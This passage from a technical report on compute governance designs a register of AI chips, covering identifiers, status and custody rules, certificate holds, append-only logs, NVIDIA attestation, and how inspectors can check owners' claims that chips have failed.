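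If two devices use the same key, a valid signature shows only that the signer has the key. A register that identifies chips by public key would merge the two into a single entry. An inspector with both devices in hand could tell them apart by their ECIDs, and manufacturing records could show which one originally received the key. Detecting the duplicate remotely is harder, partly because a single genuine chip can also answer through two network addresses.

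### Choosing the main identifier

The fused number is the only identifier in the table that correctly identifies the chip in all six cases. The device identity key fails when a chip loses it or someone copies it. The serial number fails whenever a die is separated from its board. A register should therefore use the fused number as its main identifier and store the others as linked attributes.

The drawback is that a remote verifier receives the chip's device identity public key, not its fused number. The manufacturer would have to give the register a list that pairs each die's fused number with its public key. The register could then use the key in each routine report to find the right entry, and the fused number would matter mainly when an inspector physically examined the chip.

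If the manufacturer refused, the public key would be the next best choice. The register's keepers would then have to settle cases of lost keys by hand, and a copied key could hide a chip. The public key would still be better than the serial number, because the chip proves that it holds its key with every report, whereas a serial number is only a claim by whoever sends it.

The linked attributes, including the module serial number, slot and label, need dates. A serial number might belong to one die from March 2026 until a repair in January 2027, and to a different die after that. If the register overwrote the old value, an inspector who later found the old board could not trace it.

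Someone also has to collect these links before anything breaks. At installation, an inspector can compare the label with the serial number the software reports and the key that signs the attestation. Once the chip is dead, the inspector may have only the label, and an owner can put a label on a different machine.

The linked attributes should also include a fingerprint, its seeds, and the driver and firmware versions in use when it was taken. A match after a repair would support the claim that the same die came back. Until someone tests whether fingerprints stay the same after repairs, a mismatch should lead to an inspection rather than an accusation.

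Manufacturers may object that fused numbers reveal production lots and wafer positions. The register could instead store a hash of each number combined with a secret value. Without the secret value, an outsider could recover the number by trying every possible lot, wafer and position, because the range of values is limited.

### Does a complete list of dies already exist?

A register based on fused numbers would be easier to build if someone already had a list of every die. nacicankaya argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for NVIDIA and others, has one. The post's title presents this as definite, but in the text nacicankaya writes only that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood".

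The ECID standard and the practice of burning identifiers into fuses during wafer test are both documented. The claim that TSMC puts such numbers on all its AI dies, and has kept the numbers for years, is nacicankaya's inference. The inference is plausible, since a manufacturer that wants to trace defects needs to know which die came from which wafer. But the post cites no statement from TSMC, and a record kept for tracing defects may be incomplete or hard to search.

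Even a complete list of dies would not be a list of accelerators, because some dies fail later tests and never reach a customer, and a B200 uses two. To match dies to accelerators, the register would need records from whoever packaged the dies and mounted them on boards, as well as NVIDIA's list of device identity keys.

nacicankaya proposes that TSMC protect its record against later tampering by publishing a cryptographic commitment to it. TSMC would hash each chip's identifier, then combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. TSMC would publish only a new root for each batch, which reveals none of the identifiers. If an employee later deleted a chip from the record, the record would no longer produce the published root. Inspectors with clearance could see the identifiers when they needed to.

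The concern about insiders has some basis. According to the post, three people, including current and former TSMC employees, were detained in Taiwan in August 2025 over the alleged theft of process secrets. Another argument in the post is that a commitment made now would be more credible than one made during a dispute.

A commitment shows that nobody has changed the list since publication, but not that the original list was correct. If TSMC left out some dies, the root would still match the incomplete list. nacicankaya considers this threat contrived, because someone would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it. That answer is reasonable for dies that already exist but weaker for future ones, because a government that expected a register to limit its computing power would have a reason to keep some dies off the list.

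The foundry's list would be most useful when an inspector found an unfamiliar chip. The inspector could use the chip's fused number to check whether TSMC had recorded making the die, then check the register to see whether anyone had reported it broken. The list alone could not show that, because its entry for a die is the same whether the die is still running or has been destroyed.

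## What the record must say and who may write it

A list of dies becomes a register when each entry also has a status, which is what the register says of the chip now. Seven statuses are enough:

- In service: the chip is installed and should attest.
- Silent: the chip should have attested but did not, and nobody has recorded a reason.
- Removed: somebody has taken the chip out of its server, and it is in storage or in transit.
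- Under repair: the vendor has the chip and has confirmed receiving it.
- Retired: the chip's owner has stopped using it for good, but the die still exists.
- Destroyed: the die can no longer compute, and a witness has confirmed it.
- Lost: the owner cannot say where the chip is.

The register should record failure as the reason for a change of status, not as a status itself, because a failed chip may be in its server, in a crate or at the vendor. A sale doesn't need its own status either, since it only changes the owner. If a vendor repairs a chip and sells it to someone else, the chip goes back into service under its old entry with a new owner.

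A chip that answers a nonce with a failing report has still responded, so it stays listed as in service, with an open fault. A spare that the owner has switched off can also stay listed as in service if the owner gave notice of the outage and the notice has an end date. Without an end date, an owner could sell 5,000 spares and leave them listed as switched off indefinitely.

The register also needs a grace period before it marks a chip silent, because servers often go down for repairs. A 24-hour period would have covered even the 23-hour outage on Delta, but it would give somebody who has sold a chip an extra day before the register marks it silent.

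### Who may change a status

The rules in this table are a design and do not describe a deployed system. An inspector here is anyone who is independent of the owner and vendor and whom the register's users have agreed to trust.

| From | To | Who signs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | In service | Vendor, owner and inspector | Valid report; identifiers recorded at installation |
| In service | Silent | Verifier | Unanswered nonces and the last valid report |
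| Silent | In service | Verifier | Valid report with the same device identity key |
| In service or silent | Removed | Owner | Reason, time and start of the custody record |
| Removed | Under repair | Vendor | Receipt naming the chip, not only the crate |
| Under repair | Removed | Vendor | Result of the repair and a shipping record |
| Removed | In service | Owner and verifier | Re-enrolment checks |
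| Removed or under repair | Retired | Holder and inspector | Identity check and reason |
| Retired | Removed | Holder and inspector | Identity check and reason for the reversal |
| Retired | Destroyed | Inspector | Identity check before destruction, then proof of it |
| Silent or removed | Lost | Owner and inspector | Result of a search, or a theft report |
| Lost | Removed | Inspector | The chip itself, with its identity checked |

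The custody record is the signed evidence of who held a chip between its removal and its return or destruction. Re-enrolment is the set of checks and entries that brings a removed chip back into service under its old history.

Under the rules in the table, an owner can mark a chip as removed within minutes and without approval, but cannot reduce its own chip total alone. The removed chip still counts towards that total, so falsely reporting a working chip as broken gains the owner nothing at this stage. The total falls only when another party accepts responsibility for the chip or an inspector confirms its destruction. When the vendor signs a receipt, for example, the chip moves to the vendor's total. Lost chips should stay on the owner's total, because otherwise reporting a chip as lost would be the easiest way to hide it.

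Some changes are missing from the table on purpose. An owner can't move a chip straight from silent to destroyed, because that would skip the custody record that starts at removal and the identity check at retirement. Nobody can delete an entry either. If a technician records the wrong chip, the correction is a new entry that refers to the mistaken one.

Inspectors are likely to be scarce. In the illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips, the operator removes 5,000 a year and 1,000 of those leave for good. Under these rules an inspector has to sign for the 1,000 and for any lost chips. The other 4,000 need the vendor's signature or a successful re-enrolment, and inspectors could check a random sample of them.

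### Three places that state a chip's status

Information about a chip's condition can also come from outside the register. Some chips sign a claim about their own condition, and the manufacturer can publish the status of the device certificate.

| Where | Who writes it | Available while the chip is silent? | What it tells a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle claim | The chip | No | Which mode the chip is in |
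| Certificate status | The manufacturer | Yes, if the verifier kept the certificate | Whether to accept the chip's key |
| Register | Owner, vendor, inspector and verifier | Yes | Where the chip is, and who said so |

*Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (RFC 9783), by Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, gives a detailed example of a lifecycle claim. RFC 9783 is not an IETF standard. It covers devices built to security specifications from Arm, a British processor designer. Every report from such a device must include a 16-bit number for its lifecycle state. The first eight bits give a standard state, from assembly and test, through provisioning and "secured", to "decommissioned". The manufacturer can define the last eight bits and could use them for a finer distinction such as "repaired".

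Under the Arm rules, a verifier can trust a report only if the device is in the secured state or in one debugging state that leaves its security core untouched. The verifier therefore has no grounds to trust a report that says "decommissioned", which is the state a register would most need to record. The claim is good evidence that a chip is in normal use, but a register would have poor evidence of a chip's retirement if it relied on the claim alone.

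Open designs for the security block inside a larger chip have lifecycle states closer to those in the register. OpenTitan has one state for chips returned to the vendor for analysis and another for scrap. Newer versions of Caliptra, a design meant for data-centre chips, borrow OpenTitan's lifecycle scheme. A chip in OpenTitan's scrap state can't run code, so it can't sign a statement that it has been scrapped, and someone else has to record that.

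A register could also use the boot seed, an optional field in Arm's format. The seed is a value created each time a device starts, so that a verifier can tell reports from different sessions apart. A chip removed and reinstalled between two nonces would have a new seed. An ordinary reboot also changes the seed, so a new one is only a reason to look at what else happened that hour.

Suppose the three places disagree. The register records that a chip was removed in May because its power circuit failed. In July the verifier receives a report with the chip's device identity key. The signature is valid, the lifecycle claim is "secured", and the manufacturer's service lists the certificate as good.

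None of these statements need be a technical error. The lifecycle claim describes the chip's mode at the time of the report. The certificate is good because nobody has revoked it. The register holds what the owner said in May, and several histories could explain why that no longer fits:

- The chip was never broken. A technician reseated it, it started, and nobody updated the register.
- The technician recorded the wrong chip, and the broken one was its neighbour.
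- The vendor repaired the chip and somebody installed it without re-enrolment.
- Somebody copied the chip's key, and another device is answering.
- The owner made a false failure report.

The signed report is much better evidence than the register of whether something with that key is running, but it doesn't show why the owner declared a failure. The verifier should therefore record the report next to the existing status and ask for an explanation, without changing the status. If every good report switched the chip back to "in service", the register would no longer show the contradiction when an owner was caught with a chip it had written off.

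If the verifier treated every contradiction as cheating, honest mistakes would cause more false alarms than it could handle. If the operator of the illustrative cluster recorded the wrong chip in 1% of its 5,000 removals a year, 50 chips a year would attest while listed in the register as removed.

If the register lists a chip as in service but the manufacturer has revoked its certificate because somebody may have copied the key, further valid signatures are weak evidence that the original chip is still there. An inspector would have to read the chip's fused number to check.

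### Hold and permanent revocation

Device certificates generally use the X.509 format, which lets the issuer withdraw a certificate before it expires. The issuer can publish withdrawals in a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file that anyone can download. It can also run an online service that reports the status of individual certificates using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

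Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, the IETF document also known as RFC 5280, defines the reasons an issuer can give. They suit people and websites better than chips, but four of them could serve a register:

- "keyCompromise", if somebody may have copied the chip's key.
- "superseded", if the manufacturer has issued a new certificate for the chip.
- "cessationOfOperation", if the chip has been destroyed.
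- "certificateHold", if the chip is away and may come back.

A hold is a reversible suspension of a certificate. While it lasts, software should treat the certificate as revoked. To end a hold, the issuer leaves the certificate off its next complete list of revoked certificates. If the issuer also publishes delta lists, which contain only the changes since an earlier list, it enters the certificate there with the code "removeFromCRL". The issuer can also make the revocation permanent by changing the listed reason.

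The same removal code can mean that a certificate has expired. But if a chip's certificates run to the end of the year 9999, as in Intel's sample, a removal would in practice mean a release from hold.

A hold suits a chip that is removed or under repair. The device identity key is fused into the die, so the vendor can't simply give the repaired chip a new one. If the chip's certificate were permanently revoked, the manufacturer would have to issue a new certificate for the old key, and every verifier would have to link the two certificates to the same chip. But a hold is too weak if somebody may have copied the key, because releasing the hold would also make the copy usable again.

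Neither measure stops a chip from computing with confidential computing switched off. A hold mostly protects customers who check attestation, because a buyer who never asks for it won't notice that the certificate is on hold. A hold could even make a diverted chip harder to notice if verifiers threw away the reports it sent. Verifiers should refuse to trust such a chip but still record that it sent a report.

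A revocation list is also a poor record of past holds. Once a hold ends, the next complete list omits it, so someone who reads only the current list can't tell that the chip was ever away. The register has to keep that information itself.

However, a register needs two dates that it can borrow from the format. Cooper separates the revocation date, when the issuer processed the revocation, from the invalidity date, when the problem is known or suspected to have begun. The invalidity date may be earlier than the dates of lists the issuer has already published, but the revocation date should not be. An owner may honestly discover on Friday that a chip left on Monday, so readers should be able to see both when it left and when its departure was reported.

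The industry's rules for website certificates do not allow the hold code, according to Entrust's *Use of CRL Reason Codes Updated* (2023). Entrust, a certificate issuer, expected similar practices for the other kinds of certificate it issues. A chip manufacturer runs its own certificate system and can allow holds, but they may have been little used in standard software.

Certificates can also stop working without anyone revoking them. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, describes a case in which a tenant leases a device from a data-centre operator and issues its own identity certificate for it. The device derives the matching key partly from its firmware and the owner's configuration, so changing either one changes the key, and the certificate no longer matches. Restoring the old firmware and configuration makes the certificate work again.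 A repair that updated the firmware could therefore look like a revocation to the tenant. Whoever keeps the register should not record it as a change in the device's status.

### What NVIDIA makes visible

NVIDIA has much of the machinery for a hold. Version 3.0 of its attestation results has separate entries for three certificate chains: the one behind the chip's report, and those behind the expected measurements for the driver and for the firmware. For each chain, NVIDIA lists these fields:

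- a certificate status, which is valid, expired, invalid or revoked
- the answer from the online status service, which is good, revoked or unknown
- the reason for any revocation

Version 2.0 combines the checks on a certificate chain into a single true-or-false result, so a register would need version 3.0 to tell an expired certificate from a revoked one.

The results also include a warning when a certificate is on hold. NVIDIA does not specify which certificate in its description of the warning, but its documentation for the command-line verifier describes an option to continue despite a hold on certificates in the files of expected measurements. The documented use of a hold is therefore to suspend a firmware or driver version for every chip that runs it, rather than to suspend one chip that has gone to a repair depot.

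The results include a debug status, which shows whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on. If they were still on when a chip came back from repair, that would be worth asking about. The results have no lifecycle field like Arm's, and no boot seed. The device identifier has the same field name as Arm's, which Tschofenig and colleagues define as the identifier of the device's attestation key, but NVIDIA calls its own only a "Universal Entity Id". Before a register's operator used it to find a chip's entry, NVIDIA would need to confirm that it stays the same after firmware updates and repairs.

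The online status service could help with silent chips because it works without the chip's participation. The example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* needs only the chip's certificate and the chain above it. A verifier that stored both while the chip was working could check their status daily while the chip was away. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service started in July 2023 with H100 device certificates and added support for NVSwitch, the chip that links GPUs to one another, in August 2024.

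A hold on a certificate would take time to reach every verifier. The status answer in NVIDIA's example is valid for one day. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that stores status answers on the customer's premises, including for systems cut off from the internet, where an answer could presumably be older still. Intel offers a verifier that checks GPU evidence locally, but says the verifier still gets certificate status from NVIDIA, so NVIDIA's decisions about a certificate also affect verifiers that other companies run.

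The meaning of a "good" answer for a returned chip depends on what NVIDIA does with certificates after a return. A search of its public documentation found no statement that it suspends or revokes the certificates of returned or scrapped units. NVIDIA's site for its device identity system links to certificate policies and guidance on checking certificates, and NVIDIA (2023) lists a page there for reporting a compromise. The company may have an unpublished practice for returns. Until it explains how it handles them, "good" could mean that the chip is healthy, scrapped or on its way to a new buyer.

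NVIDIA treats revocation as final in its advice to users. If a GPU's certificate chain contains a revoked certificate, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. NVIDIA also tells users to replace a device whose certificate is expired or invalid. Neither recommendation mentions waiting for a hold to end.

The guide also lists an error code that NVIDIA's verification service returns, with an empty set of results, when a certificate has been revoked. It is unclear how this fits with the reason field in version 3.0. A register shouldn't depend on receiving the reason, and it should take the chip's identity from the evidence it submitted, in case the reply omits that identity.

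### Keeping old entries from changing

Signatures show who wrote an entry, but they don't stop the keeper of the register from deleting one. An owner that kept its own register could delete the entry for a removal once everyone had forgotten about it. An append-only log makes such deletions detectable. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, works this way.

The log uses a Merkle tree, the structure that nacicankaya proposed for TSMC's list of dies. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are h1 to h4, the root is

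R4 = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4))

where H is the hash function. The keeper signs the root and gives it to the log's readers, who need to store only this one short value.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that the third entry is included, the keeper supplies the entry, h4 and H(h1, h2). The reader hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4, combines that result with H(h1, h2), and compares the final hash with R4. If the keeper had altered the entry, the two would not match. The proof grows slowly with the log. For a million entries it takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

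A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the old entries. After two more entries, the new root is

R6 = H(R4, H(h5, h6))

The keeper supplies H(h5, h6). A reader who kept R4 combines the two and checks that the result is R6. If the keeper had deleted the third entry in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to R4, and no value for the right half that anyone could feasibly find would make the sum come out. (When the old log's length is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, but the idea is the same.)

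An inclusion proof can still mislead, because an owner could give a valid proof that a chip's "in service" entry is in the log without disclosing the later "retired" entry. The simplest protection is for the verifier to keep a copy of the whole log. In the illustrative cluster, 5,000 removals a year with ten entries each would add 50,000 entries a year, or 50 megabytes at a kilobyte each. Hourly attestation results would take far more room, but they can stay outside the log.

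A dishonest keeper can also maintain two logs. For example, an owner could show the vendor a log in which a chip came back from repair, and show an inspector one in which the chip went to a shredder. Each log grows consistently, so each reader's checks succeed. The vendor and the inspector would find out only by comparing roots for the same number of entries.

They can automate the comparison by appointing witnesses. A witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root the witness signed, and readers ignore roots without enough signatures. If there are three witnesses and a root needs two signatures, an owner could get readers to accept two conflicting logs only if at least one witness signed both, through dishonesty or carelessness.

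As with TSMC's list, none of this makes the entries true, but an owner who lies on the first day can't later change the lie to fit what an inspector has found.

### One chip's entries

This example record is for a hypothetical H100 whose owner sends it for repair and gets the same unit back. M1 and M2 are the serial numbers of two boards.

| | Happened | Recorded | Status after | Entry | Signed by |
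|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Mar 2025 | 3 Mar | In service | First valid report. Fused number, device identity key, board M1, server and slot | Vendor, owner, inspector |
| 2 | 11 Aug | 12 Aug | In service | Diagnostics switched off a faulty memory channel. Reports failed, then passed after a driver update | Owner, verifier |
| 3 | 1 Nov | 2 Nov | Silent | No answer for 24 hours | Verifier |
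| 4 | 3 Nov | 4 Nov | Removed | Chip does not start. Owner suspects the power circuit | Owner |
| 5 | 5 Nov | 5 Nov | Removed | Carrier collects a sealed crate | Owner, carrier |
| 6 | 10 Nov | 10 Nov | Under repair | Seal intact. Label shows M1 | Vendor |
| 7 | 24 Nov | 24 Nov | Under repair | Die and package moved to board M2. Fused number and key match entry 1 | Vendor |
| 8 | 26 Nov | 26 Nov | Removed | Shipped to the owner | Vendor, carrier |
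| 9 | 1 Dec | 1 Dec | Removed | Crate received | Owner |
| 10 | 3 Dec | 3 Dec | In service | Re-enrolled with the old key, board M2 and a new slot | Owner, verifier |

Entry 2 is based on a diagnostic step that NVIDIA describes. The step is run before a customer returns a GPU, and it can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses. The GPU still works normally afterward, but its measurements have changed. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 lack the new expected values, so attestation fails even though nobody has tampered with anything. Without entry 2, an inspector who found those failures a year later might suspect an attack.

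Entry 4 uses the word "suspects" because nobody has checked the cause the owner gives. What evidence such a claim needs is a separate question. The vendor's receipt in entry 6 relies only on a label and a seal, because the chip could not start. The first strong identification comes two weeks later in entry 7, when the chip has power and can sign with its key. If the vendor had found a different die under the M1 label, the dispute would be about the three weeks between 3 and 24 November.

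The manufacturer could put the device certificate on hold after entry 4 and release it at entry 10. The verifier would have to allow for the hold during the re-enrolment checks. Otherwise the device could not return until the hold was released, and the hold could not be released until the device returned.

The chip was out of its server for 30 days. For 14 of those days it was in storage or in transit, and only the owner, the vendor and a carrier could vouch for it. If the average removed chip in the illustrative cluster followed this timetable, about 190 of the 411 chips away at any moment would be in storage or in transit.

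Under advance replacement, the record would start the same way, but at entry 8 the vendor would keep the repaired chip as stock, and a later entry would name a new owner. The replacement unit would have its own record from the start, even if it went into the old slot.

### Who keeps the register

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide register of AI chips and a chain of custody for each in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They draw on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and want these tools to support a pause in the training of dangerous models. They acknowledge that neither the political will nor the institutions can be taken for granted. A register for a narrower purpose, such as enforcing export rules, could start with a single keeper.

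| Keeper | Knows at first hand | Reason for doubt | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Removals and faults | Gains most from a false entry | Details stay with the owner |
| Vendor | Manufacture, repairs and returns | Depends on the owner's business | Vendor sees all its customers' fleets |
| Regulator | Only what others report or inspectors find | Foreign owners may suspect its motives | A leak would expose many owners at once |
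| Shared | Each party's own part | Parties may collude | Depends on what each may read |

A register kept by the owner is the cheapest option, because large operators already keep inventories. With an append-only log and outside witnesses, outsiders could at least tell whether the owner had changed its account of an event, but they would still depend on the owner for the first account.

The vendor is best placed to identify a chip because it has the list of keys and handles returns. NVIDIA already answers queries about the certificates of its H100s. But a vendor learns that a chip has been removed only when the owner reports it or sends the chip back, and it would be policing its own customers. It also has a reason to withhold records, because a register open to outsiders would reveal failure rates that chip vendors don't publish.

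Unlike companies or a log, a regulator can demand entries and send inspectors. But under an agreement between rival states, each side would be very unlikely to let the other's regulator hold a full list of its clusters.

Confidentiality depends on the technical design as well as on who keeps the record. If every returned chip's certificate were put on hold, a competitor could count the vendor's returns from a public revocation list. An online status service reveals less, because it answers only queries about certificates that the requester can already identify. NVIDIA seems to use both methods for at least some certificates. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* reproduces a certificate for signing expected firmware measurements that contains the addresses of a status service and a downloadable revocation list.

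An append-only log can also keep its entries private. The owner hashes each entry together with a random value and puts only the hash in the log. When an inspector asks about a chip, the owner hands over the entry and the random value, and the inspector checks them against the log. Outsiders see only the number of entries. That number would still reveal roughly how often an owner's chips change status, so several owners might prefer to pool their entries in one log. Because the entries are hidden, readers can't find a chip's latest status by searching their own copies of the log, so a party with full access, probably the inspector, has to do the search.

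A shared register best fits the rules on who signs what. The owner writes the removals, the vendor writes the receipts, and the verifier and inspectors write what they observe. Each party keeps a copy and acts as a witness for the others. A shared register takes more work to set up, and the parties have to agree on who may join and who settles disputes.

An owner and a vendor can cheat together no matter who keeps the record. The vendor can sign a receipt for a chip that never left the owner's building, and the signatures would be valid and every copy of the log would match. To detect this, somebody would have to go to the repair depot and ask to see the chip.

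## Chips that cannot answer: failed, missing or removed

Most owners who report a broken chip are presumably telling the truth, but an inspector has little to check the report against. The difficulty comes down to a short argument:

1. A working chip can prove that it works.
2. A dead chip cannot prove that it is dead.
3. An owner can keep a working chip silent.
4. A failure report therefore rests on the owner's word unless someone examines the hardware.

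An owner can exploit this to hide a working chip by falsely reporting that it has failed. The argument is mostly sound, but every step has exceptions, some of which help an inspector.

### Testing the argument

A working chip can prove that it holds its key, but this doesn't prove that it can compute properly, because a chip can sign a report even if some of its memory or processors are faulty. To test computation too, a verifier could give the chip a timed task, such as the race between processors that Tee and Happel used for fingerprinting. Honest owners have little reason to refuse, so this step causes few problems.

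An owner's claim that a chip is dead is hard to check remotely. A chip that doesn't start can't respond, but neither can a healthy chip that is unplugged. A partly failed chip may still be able to sign attestations, but its owner can't easily prove how much capacity it has lost, because the owner could also make a healthy chip run slowly or return wrong answers. A remote test can show that a chip can do at least a certain amount of work, but not that it can't do more.

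The one partial exception is a chip on which NVIDIA's diagnostics have permanently switched off a faulty memory channel. The changed measurements in its later reports are signed evidence of a loss that the owner can't easily reverse. This only helps with chips that can still sign reports, which are the ones an inspector worries about least.

The ability to sign and the ability to compute can fail separately:

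| Condition | Can the chip sign? | Can it compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed power circuit on the board | No | Not until someone repairs the board |
| One faulty memory channel | Yes | Yes, with less memory |
| Broken link to neighbouring GPUs | Yes | Yes, but it is less useful for large training runs |
| Lost or unreadable key | No | Possibly |
| Healthy but unplugged | No | Yes, once someone plugs it in |

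The first row shows that "dead" can be temporary. The board has failed, but the die may still be good, and a competent workshop could have it running again within days. An inspector can confirm that the unit doesn't start, as reported, but that doesn't establish whether the chip will ever compute again.

An owner needs no skill to stop a working chip from answering, because the owner controls the power, the network and the server. Some governance proposals would have chips stop computing unless they regularly receive a fresh licence. An owner could still keep such a chip from answering but would gain little by it. Chips already in use, such as the H100, need no such licence, so this deterrent does not apply to them.

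The conclusion leaves out a third possibility, that somebody watches the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. If a camera shows that an unresponsive chip has been lying unpowered on a shelf since March, the inspectors have little need to find out whether it is broken as long as it stays in view.

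Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. They seem well suited to exposing false failure reports, because someone has to take each healthy chip out of its server and someone has to ship it. An owner who does this hundreds of times needs quite a few people to stay silent.

### Evidence short of an examination

The best time to collect evidence about a failure is before the chip stops responding. If every routine report included a signed count of the chip's errors, the verifier would have a recent count even for a chip that failed suddenly. Today an outsider gets such counts from software on the owner's server, where the owner can alter them. A manufacturer would have to add the counts to the signed report.

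Even a signed error count would be weak evidence that a chip had failed. Delta's A100s averaged about 33 critical errors each, and engineers replaced fewer than one in a hundred of the chips. An owner who wanted to divert chips could pick some with long, genuine error histories, or produce many such errors on purpose by running faulty code. A signed record that a chip had used up its spare memory rows would be more convincing, because it describes damage that the chip can no longer repair in place.

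Advance notice makes planned removals easier to verify. If an owner announces on Monday that it will remove a chip on Thursday, the verifier can send a last nonce on Thursday morning, and an inspector can visit unannounced. The owner can also record that the chip still works, which is easier to check than a claim that it has failed. If AI clusters followed the pattern of Titan's mass replacement, more than half of removals could come with notice and a final report. Inspectors could then concentrate on sudden failures.

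A deadline prevents an owner from postponing an explanation forever. The register marks a chip silent after 24 hours. The owner could then have, say, 14 days to bring the chip back, start a custody record or show the chip to an inspector. If the owner did none of these, an inspector would search for the chip, and the register would list it as lost if the inspector did not find it.

Meanwhile the chip still counts towards the owner's total, so the burden of proof falls on the owner, even an honest one whose chip really is dead. That burden looks bearable. If 1,000 chips leave the illustrative cluster for good each year, at an even rate, and inspectors clear them once a year, an average of 500 dead chips would count towards the total, or 0.5% of the cluster.

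The vendor's diagnosis is better evidence than the owner's, but how much better depends on where the vendor makes it. If the diagnostic program runs on the owner's server, the owner could edit the output file or run the program on a different, broken chip. At the repair depot, the vendor can power the unit separately and test the die. Its engineers can often tell a burnt power circuit from a cracked package, which matters because a chip with a cracked package probably won't run again, while one with a burnt power circuit will. Even a signed diagnosis is less reliable if the vendor isn't independent of the owner, who may be a large customer.

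Custody records and seals cover the time between these observations. An intact seal that is hard to copy shows that nobody opened the crate on the way, but not what was packed in it. If the owner packs and seals the crate alone, the wrong chip can arrive with the seal unbroken and every signature in order. Somebody independent therefore needs to identify the chip before sealing the crate, preferably while the chip can still sign.

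### Treating a missed heartbeat as an attack

Research on attesting groups of small devices treats a failure to respond much more strictly. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016) proposed DARPA ("Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks", unrelated to the US defence agency), a protocol for networks of embedded devices, such as sensors, that an attacker might capture and open up.

Ordinary attestation has trouble with that attacker, because someone who extracts a device's key can sign whatever they like. Ibrahim and colleagues assumed that a physical attack takes time and that the attacker has to disable the device while it lasts. Their protocol looks for the absence:

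1. Each device regularly sends the others a heartbeat, a short authenticated message showing that it is present.
2. The interval between heartbeats is shorter than the shortest plausible physical attack.
3. The other devices keep a record of the heartbeats they receive.
4. The verifier collects these records later. If a device missed a heartbeat, the verifier treats it as possibly tampered with, even if it has since returned and its reports look normal.

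The reasoning also applies to AI chips. If a GPU was out of its server for three days, someone might have copied its key, and no later signature would reveal this. But the rule assumes that devices rarely disappear for innocent reasons, which is not true in a large GPU cluster.

In the illustrative cluster, a verifier that followed the DARPA rule strictly would investigate hundreds of reboots for every chip that had left its server. An estimated 600 to 700 chips are unavailable at any moment. Dividing that number by Delta's average service times of 0.88 and 2.2 hours gives roughly 8,000 to 16,000 absences a day, though the true number is probably lower because the availability estimate is pessimistic. The operator physically removes about 14 chips a day.

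The two threats also require checks at different intervals. Someone might copy a key during a short absence, so a verifier worried about copying needs frequent heartbeats. A diverted chip stays missing, so a verifier looking for diversion can wait a day for chips that are only rebooting to come back. The register's operator could log short absences without acting on them, and check the log if a chip later behaved strangely.

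Ibrahim and colleagues also assume an outside attacker who captures devices one at a time, leaving the remaining devices to detect the absence. The owner of a GPU cluster can switch off a whole building for maintenance, which stops all the monitoring devices at once. The owner also runs the network that would carry the heartbeats. Peer monitoring might still catch a technician who steals chips without the owner's knowledge, but it offers much less protection against the owner.

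### What nuclear inspectors do after a gap

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with gaps in its observations for decades. Measuring a container of nuclear material takes time and equipment, so inspectors measure it once, seal it and often leave a camera in the room. As long as the seal is intact and the recording is complete, they can rely on the old measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

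When a seal breaks or a camera fails, the inspectors count and measure the material again, in full or by taking a sample. Seals and cameras can fail without any theft, so the inspectors don't presume that the state has cheated, but they don't accept its assurance that nothing moved either. A gap makes more work for everyone, but it needn't lead to an accusation.

This suits AI chips better than the DARPA rule does. Scher and Thiergart propose much the same sequence for chips, in which inspectors first locate the chips and then monitor them continuously. For a removed chip, the initial measurement would be an identity check at the server, followed by a seal on the crate. If the seal arrived broken, someone would identify the chip again, using its key if it could start and the fused number on its die if it could not.

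The method works poorly for items that are very hard to measure again, such as spent reactor fuel inside a welded storage cask. For these, the IAEA uses two independent measures, such as a seal and a camera, so that custody isn't lost if one fails. A die with damaged test circuitry poses a similar problem, because its fused number may never be readable again. Inspectors should therefore protect custody most carefully for the most badly damaged chips, even though they look the least worth guarding.

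A new measurement also covers only what inspectors can find. In June 2022 the IAEA lost camera surveillance of Iran's centrifuge workshops. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made, and could not restore it. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but had no independent figure for how many there should be. A chip register that was complete before such a gap would let inspectors identify which chips were missing from a new count, though not where they had gone.

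### Examining a sample

Examining every chip that an owner declares dead would be expensive, but inspectors can learn a lot from a few. Suppose that an owner has declared 1,000 chips dead, and that 50 of these declarations are false because the chips either work or aren't there. An inspector picks chips at random and examines them. The chance that the first is truly dead is 950/1,000. If it is, the chance for the next is 949/999, and so on. For *n* chips, the chance of finding nothing wrong is

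950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × (951 − *n*)/(1,001 − *n*)

With 57 chips, the inspector has about a 4.9% chance of finding no false declarations, and so a just over 95% chance of finding at least one. With 56 chips, the chance of finding at least one is just under 95%.

| False declarations among 1,000 | Chips to examine for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

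The sample size depends mostly on the fraction of declarations that are false and hardly at all on the number of chips declared dead. If an owner declared 10,000 chips dead and 500 of the declarations were false, the inspector would need to examine 59 chips, only two more than before.

Examining a random sample of reported removals is much more informative than comparing failure rates. If an owner reported 5,000 removals when only 4,000 were real, published rates could not expose the false reports, but examining 14 of the 5,000 at random would give a better than 95% chance of finding one.

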